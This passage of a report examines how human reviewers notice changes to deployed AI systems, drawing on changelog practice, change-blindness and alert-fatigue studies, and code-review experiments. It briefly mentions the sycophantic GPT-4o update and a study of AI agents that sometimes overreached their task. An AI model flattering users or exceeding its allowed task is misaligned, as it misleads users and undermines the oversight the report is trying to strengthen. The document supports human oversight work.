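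Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is already organised in a way that would suit this, though someone would still have to write down which changes affect which claims. Its argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims, some with parts. Claim 3.1 rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models, claim 3.3 on the training processes used for the models in the report, and claim 5 on measures to limit harm. A new training process would clearly put claim 3.3 in doubt but leave much of the evidence for claim 3.1 intact, and a change to internal monitoring would affect claim 5.

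### What a changelog entry should contain

Reviewers can apply triggers and mark claims only if they know what changed. The table compares an invented changelog entry for a help-desk model update with OpenAI's 28 May 2026 release note for GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Field | Invented entry | OpenAI's note |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Weights; prompt and tools unchanged | GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API; no indication of which part changed |
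| Identifiers | Old and new snapshot names, release date, hash of the prompt | Model name and date |
| Reason | Customers found answers too long | To improve style and quality |
| Expected effects | Answers about 20% shorter | More natural answers, easier to read, with fewer long or bullet-heavy ones |
| Tests run | Accuracy, refusals, 600 insurance answers | None mentioned |
| Tests not run | Languages other than English; long conversations | None mentioned |
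| Known regressions | Deadline missing from 3% of answers, up from 1% | None mentioned, though the note announces the removal of canvas, an editing feature |
| Approver | Name, role and date; one tester objected | None mentioned |

The insurer's reviewer can act on the invented entry at once. It gives a reason to doubt claim 1, a figure to check, and a warning that nobody has tested answers in Spanish. OpenAI's note is a fair description for someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails. A business would learn from it that answers might get shorter, but not whether they left anything out.

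The field for tests not run is easy to leave out because few people like listing what they skipped. An entry for the sycophantic GPT-4o could truthfully have said "passed all launch tests", but its most useful line would have been "no launch test for sycophancy", which might have made someone stop. Recording objections would also have preserved the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off.

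Companies sometimes provide this kind of detail. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that a new version of ChatGPT's voice mode could lower audio quality in some cases and occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements or music. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 30 October 2026 announce the end of a faster mode for Claude Opus 4.8. The entry gives the exact request that will stop working, the date, the error customers will get and the model to use instead. Both entries would save a customer time, though neither covers all the fields.

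Developers could keep the short notice for the public and link it to a full entry for reviewers. They should write both before the release. Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version of its safety framework on the day that version takes effect, which gives outsiders a complete record of the change but no time to object beforehand.

### Reasons for withholding details

Some details should stay private. If a developer fixes a filter that let people obtain weapons instructions, an exact description of the fault could help attackers find similar ones or exploit it in a model that still has it. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors, and test questions lose their value if they end up in training data.

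Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. It promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly. SB 53 also allows redactions, for reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

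A changelog should say when it leaves something out, so that readers can ask about it. An entry could read: "We changed the filter for biological weapons on 3 December. We repeated the jailbreak tests, and the results did not get worse. We are withholding the method for safety reasons." (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.) A reviewer could use this entry to decide which claims to reconsider, and it wouldn't help an attacker. It would be hard to justify withholding the date, the component or the fact that a test result got worse, unless attackers could still exploit the weakness.

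Someone outside the team also has to be able to read the full entry, or the team could cite security to hide an embarrassing regression. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, a group it narrowed in July 2026 from all staff with regular clearance. Its policy requires outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. For less capable models, outside review is optional unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it.

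A developer can also publish a hash of the full entry on the day of the change. An auditor who later obtains the entry can then confirm that nobody has altered it, just as with a hash of the weights.

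## Presenting changes so that busy reviewers notice them

A complete changelog still fails if the reviewer overlooks the one entry that matters. Canmore's staff approved the plan even though it showed the gate. Psychologists have often studied change blindness with pictures. People see a scene, then a brief blank screen, then the same scene with one prominent object altered, and they need time and effort to find the difference. The blank hides the sudden change that would otherwise draw the eye, so they have to compare the new picture with their memory of the old one, which contains much less detail than they assume.

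A reviewer who returns to an AI system after three months relies on memory to spot what changed, unless someone provides a comparison. The reviewer may not ask for one, because people overestimate how well they notice changes. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, call this overconfidence "change blindness blindness", a term from an earlier researcher.

### Experiments with a table of changes

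The best evidence on how to display changes comes from simulated naval radar. Smallman and St. John describe two experiments in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. In the first, students watched a map with 13 or 40 moving aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. They also had to catch up on changes after a minute of mental arithmetic. Students who had only the map identified 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability to do the task dropped by 26% after they tried it.

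Other students had software that detected the changes and listed them in a table beside the map. A fixed chronological list improved performance. Red circles around the changed aircraft added nothing, probably because they cluttered the map and all looked alike. The best version let students sort the list by aircraft or by type of change, and highlighted an aircraft on the map when they selected its entry. When the map was crowded, students with this version identified changes 80% faster than those with the map alone, and 40% faster than those with the circles.

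The second experiment compared the table with instant replay. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes gave each of 35 people, including members of the public, one of five displays. The screen went blank several times for 30 or 120 seconds while about 50 aircraft kept moving.

| Display | Significant changes detected |
|---|---|
| Map only | 60% |
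| Map with a replay of the interruption at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| The same replay with markers on the changed aircraft | Nearly 80% |
| Map with a linked table of changes | 100% |

The table could be sorted, but in this experiment it listed changes in order of time. The perfect score therefore came from naming each change and linking it to the map, not from sorting.

The fifth group saw red triangles that stayed on changed aircraft until someone reported the change. This group missed few changes but made more errors than any other, because the triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people had to guess. A release note that mentions only "improvements" to a model has the same weakness.

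Plain replay was worse than no help because watching it took time. People still used it about 30 times in every 15-minute scenario and didn't lose interest as the experiment went on. A team that chooses a review tool by asking reviewers which one they like could easily choose one that is worse than having no tool.

The 100% also depended on ideal software, which recognised every significant change and listed nothing else. There were only about seven people per display.

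### The same table in a busier job

Real radar operators do more than report changes, so Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) built the table into a fuller simulation in *Supporting dynamic change detection*. Students had to classify aircraft as hostile or not, decide how urgent each threat was, and fire missiles to protect their ship. They also had to notice when a harmless aircraft turned hostile. In a second experiment, different students only had to report these changes.

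| | Defending the ship and noticing changes | Noticing changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 51 | 39 |
| Critical changes missed | 14.9% with the table, 13.2% without | Significantly fewer with the table |
| Mental load, on a scale from 1 to 10 | 7.2 with the table, 6.3 without | 6.0 with the table, 7.2 without |
| Time spent looking at the table | 2.4% | 11.5% |

The difference in missed changes in the busier job could be due to chance, but students with the table did worse there in other ways. Hostile aircraft hit their ship significantly more often. Eye tracking showed that they were also more likely to look straight at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the table, without noticing the change.

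This table listed every change, and only 8 of the 33 in each scenario were critical. The same list helped students who had nothing else to do, so its length alone doesn't explain the result. Vallières and colleagues think that reading it took attention the busier students couldn't spare, and they suggest putting the most important changes at the top.

These percentages can't reliably predict how well someone will review an AI system. Most participants were students with at most a few hours' practice, and they had seconds to react. A reviewer can take hours to compare two system prompts, and the text doesn't move. A diff program also finds every changed word, as reliably as the simulator found changed aircraft. No such program exists for a model's behaviour, so a table of behavioural changes will always be incomplete. Experienced reviewers should be better than students at judging which changes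 matter, although experience didn't help the staff in Canmore.

The finding about workload probably carries over better. If the travel insurer's reviewer checks updates between calls from angry customers, a longer, more detailed list of changes may make things worse. Setting aside an hour for the review could help more than improving the display.

### Fatigue, overload, false alarms and highlighting

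Reviewers can fail to notice a change for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | What the reviewer does | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Checks the fiftieth change less carefully than the first | Shorter sessions, with the most serious changes first |
| Overload | Skims, because there are too many changes for the time available | Fewer changes or more reviewers |
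| Habituation to false alarms | Dismisses warnings unread, because earlier ones were wrong | Fewer false and repeated warnings |
| Over-reliance on highlighting | Checks the marked places and neglects the rest | A first reading without the marks |

**Fatigue.** Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

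Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so real users may be more careful. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline. After fifty harmless requests, people also learn to expect the next one to be harmless, and people who click through quickly may see more requests.

Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

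Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. However, better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. This is evidence against the improvement explanation, but it does not settle the question.

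*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Ten months later, their output had roughly doubled. Code changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
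|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently had a fixed capacity for careful review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in a much larger collection of code changes, where human comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024.

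Less careful review did no visible harm at the company He and colleagues studied, where the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly. The AI tools may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human comments may never have prevented serious faults. But engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, so a slow decline in quality might not show up in this measure. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out hidden harm. OpenAI reversed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because users complained loudly, but an update that left a filing deadline out of 2% more answers would have stayed in place because users wouldn't have noticed the omission.

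Medicine has better measurements of overload. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.3 million computer reminders that 112 clinicians received about matters such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The study was observational, but it suggests that a reviewer can handle many updates a year more easily than many warnings about one update.

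**Habituation to false alarms.** Ancker and colleagues found that more than a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The researchers used repeats as a proxy for false alarms because they couldn't judge each reminder individually. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although an earlier study of a different alert had found a decline. Removing repeats therefore looks more promising than redesigning old warnings to seem new.

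Hospital monitors raise many false alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of the monitors' alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

Users of AI agents do the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

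Approval rates alone can't show how serious the problem of inattentive approval is. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run commands, and most of those commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do exercise judgement when the question merits it. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can reflect tiredness or deadlines as well as trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading requests to watch the work itself.

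**Over-reliance on highlighting.** In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted faults. They reviewed some programs unaided and others starting from either GPT-4's comments or a list of all the planted faults. The researchers presented the list as machine-written.

| | No help | GPT-4's comments | Complete list |
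|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average, so developers who started from them added very little. These developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had marked, while those working without the comments looked in more varied places. The comments clearly didn't save time, and the differences in time taken could be due to chance.

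Today's models find more faults than GPT-4 did, so reviewers who use them are closer to the situation in the last column. That column shows both the appeal of good highlighting and its risk, because reviewers in that group seldom had to find anything the list had missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine's comments only after the person has finished. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to see such comments first. They were reporting a preference, as the users of instant replay might have done, rather than how many faults they found.

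Automated review doesn't seem to have eliminated reviewer overload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. The survey can't establish cause, and the paper's interviews suggest that overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI.

### How much a filter should hide

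An obvious answer to overload is a filter that shows only the changes likely to matter. Suppose an update makes 400 changes, of which 4 matter. A filter catches 90% of the important ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

important changes shown = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

harmless changes shown = 0.1 × 396 = 39.6

The reviewer sees about 43 changes instead of 400, but only about 4 of them matter. With more than nine in ten flags still false alarms, reviewers will learn that a flag means little. The filter also hides some important changes. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the four, it will miss at least one in about a third of updates (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%).

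Other settings trade one problem for the other:

| Filter | Changes shown | Of which harmless | Chance that all four important changes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 11 | 8 | 24% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 43 | 40 | 66% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 30% | 123 | 119 | 96% |
| No filter | 400 | 396 | 100% |

The strict filter looks best to the person using it because more than a quarter of its flags are right, but it usually hides at least one important change. A team can use a loose setting for subjects where missing a change would have serious consequences, such as rules about medical claims, and a strict one for the rest, such as greetings.

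Filtering is worthwhile only if reviewers read the shorter list more carefully. If a reviewer would notice 60% of the important changes in the full list of 400, they would find 2.4 on average. To find as many with the middle filter, they would have to notice 67% of the 3.6 important changes it shows. The radar experiments suggest that reviewers can do this when they have time to read the list, but a reviewer who has learned to dismiss flags may not.

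Reviewers who write the filter's rules themselves aren't necessarily safer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of supervising an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. In the initial sample of 94, people who had written rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than people who decided on each request. People find it hard to foresee everything they would object to in practice.

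### Designing the display

For the travel insurer, the first screen after a model update might look like this, with invented entries.

| Group | Change | Evidence one click away | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Filing deadline absent from 3% of answers, up from 1% | The 18 answers without it, beside the old model's answers | 1: gives the deadline |
| Data storage | Memory now on by default | Old and new settings | 3: keeps no health details |
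| Style | Answers 20% shorter | Ten pairs of answers | None known |
| Style | 12 greetings reworded | Full word-level diff | None known |

The table groups changes by purpose, so the reviewer can deal with all twelve greetings at once. The evidence for grouping is encouraging but limited. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers and students to review two changes to a small computer game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved some shared code. Half the participants got both changes in one request and half got them separately, with the same three planted faults.

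| | Together | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms raised | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting the changes therefore saved the authors some pointless corrections but didn't help reviewers find faults. The edit was only about 100 lines long, and splitting may matter more when an update has forty purposes instead of two. But a developer shouldn't promise that it will help reviewers find more faults.

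The table lists the most harmful changes first, whatever their size. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites studies of code review in which files near the top get more attention and attention falls towards the end of a long change. If there are two reviewers, the second could read the lower-ranked groups in reverse order, so that one of them reaches the last groups while still fresh. Sorting hospital alerts into tiers, a similar idea, has worked in single-site trials, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, but the evidence is still limited.

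The ranking should keep minor changes at the bottom of the list, because any ranking reflects someone's judgement of what matters. The language model that summarised Claude's prompt for Simon Willison left out the change that would have mattered most to the insurer.

Each entry in the third column links to the evidence in its original setting. This follows the radar table, which worked best when selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. A reviewer who reads "absent from 3% of answers" needs to see whether those customers had asked about deadlines or about opening hours. Links also keep the first screen short. St. John and Smallman generally recommend showing details only on request, but they report that people returning to a simulated mission did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately and only the older ones stayed hidden. A reviewer returning to an AI system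 is in much the same position, so the page should show everything new since their last review as soon as it opens.

Planted changes can show whether reviewers are still paying attention, which even a good display can't do. A colleague adds a harmful edit to a copy of the system prompt, such as deleting the rule about deadlines, and sends it for review along with the real edits. The reviewer should know that this happens from time to time, and the colleague must make sure that the planted edit can't reach customers. In Anthropic's experiment, planting one command per tester revealed far more about whether people read the requests than the 97% approval rate did.

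A few planted changes can expose a serious problem but can't prove that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who misses 26% of harmful changes still has about a 5% chance of finding all ten in a test of ten. Finding all thirty in a test of thirty would be reasonable evidence of a miss rate below 10%. A team can pool results from several reviewers to reach thirty. It can also use the same planted changes to test its filter.

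Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody approves the same agent's work for too long, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Both ideas follow from their data if habituation is the cause, but they tested neither. With rotation, though, a new reviewer has no record of earlier versions and doesn't know which odd sentences in the prompt are there for a reason. The insurer could keep its regular reviewer and have someone else review every fourth update.

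Finally, someone should occasionally read the current version from start to finish without a diff. A diff directs attention to what has changed, much as GPT-4's comments directed developers to particular lines, and it can't show a mistake that was already in the baseline. It also hides contradictions between new and old text. No experiment has measured how many such problems a full reading finds in AI systems, but a typical published Claude prompt takes only about a quarter of an hour to read. To check the model's behaviour in the same way, the reviewer can read fifty new answers without the old ones beside them and judge whether each would be acceptable if this were the first version the insurer had seen.
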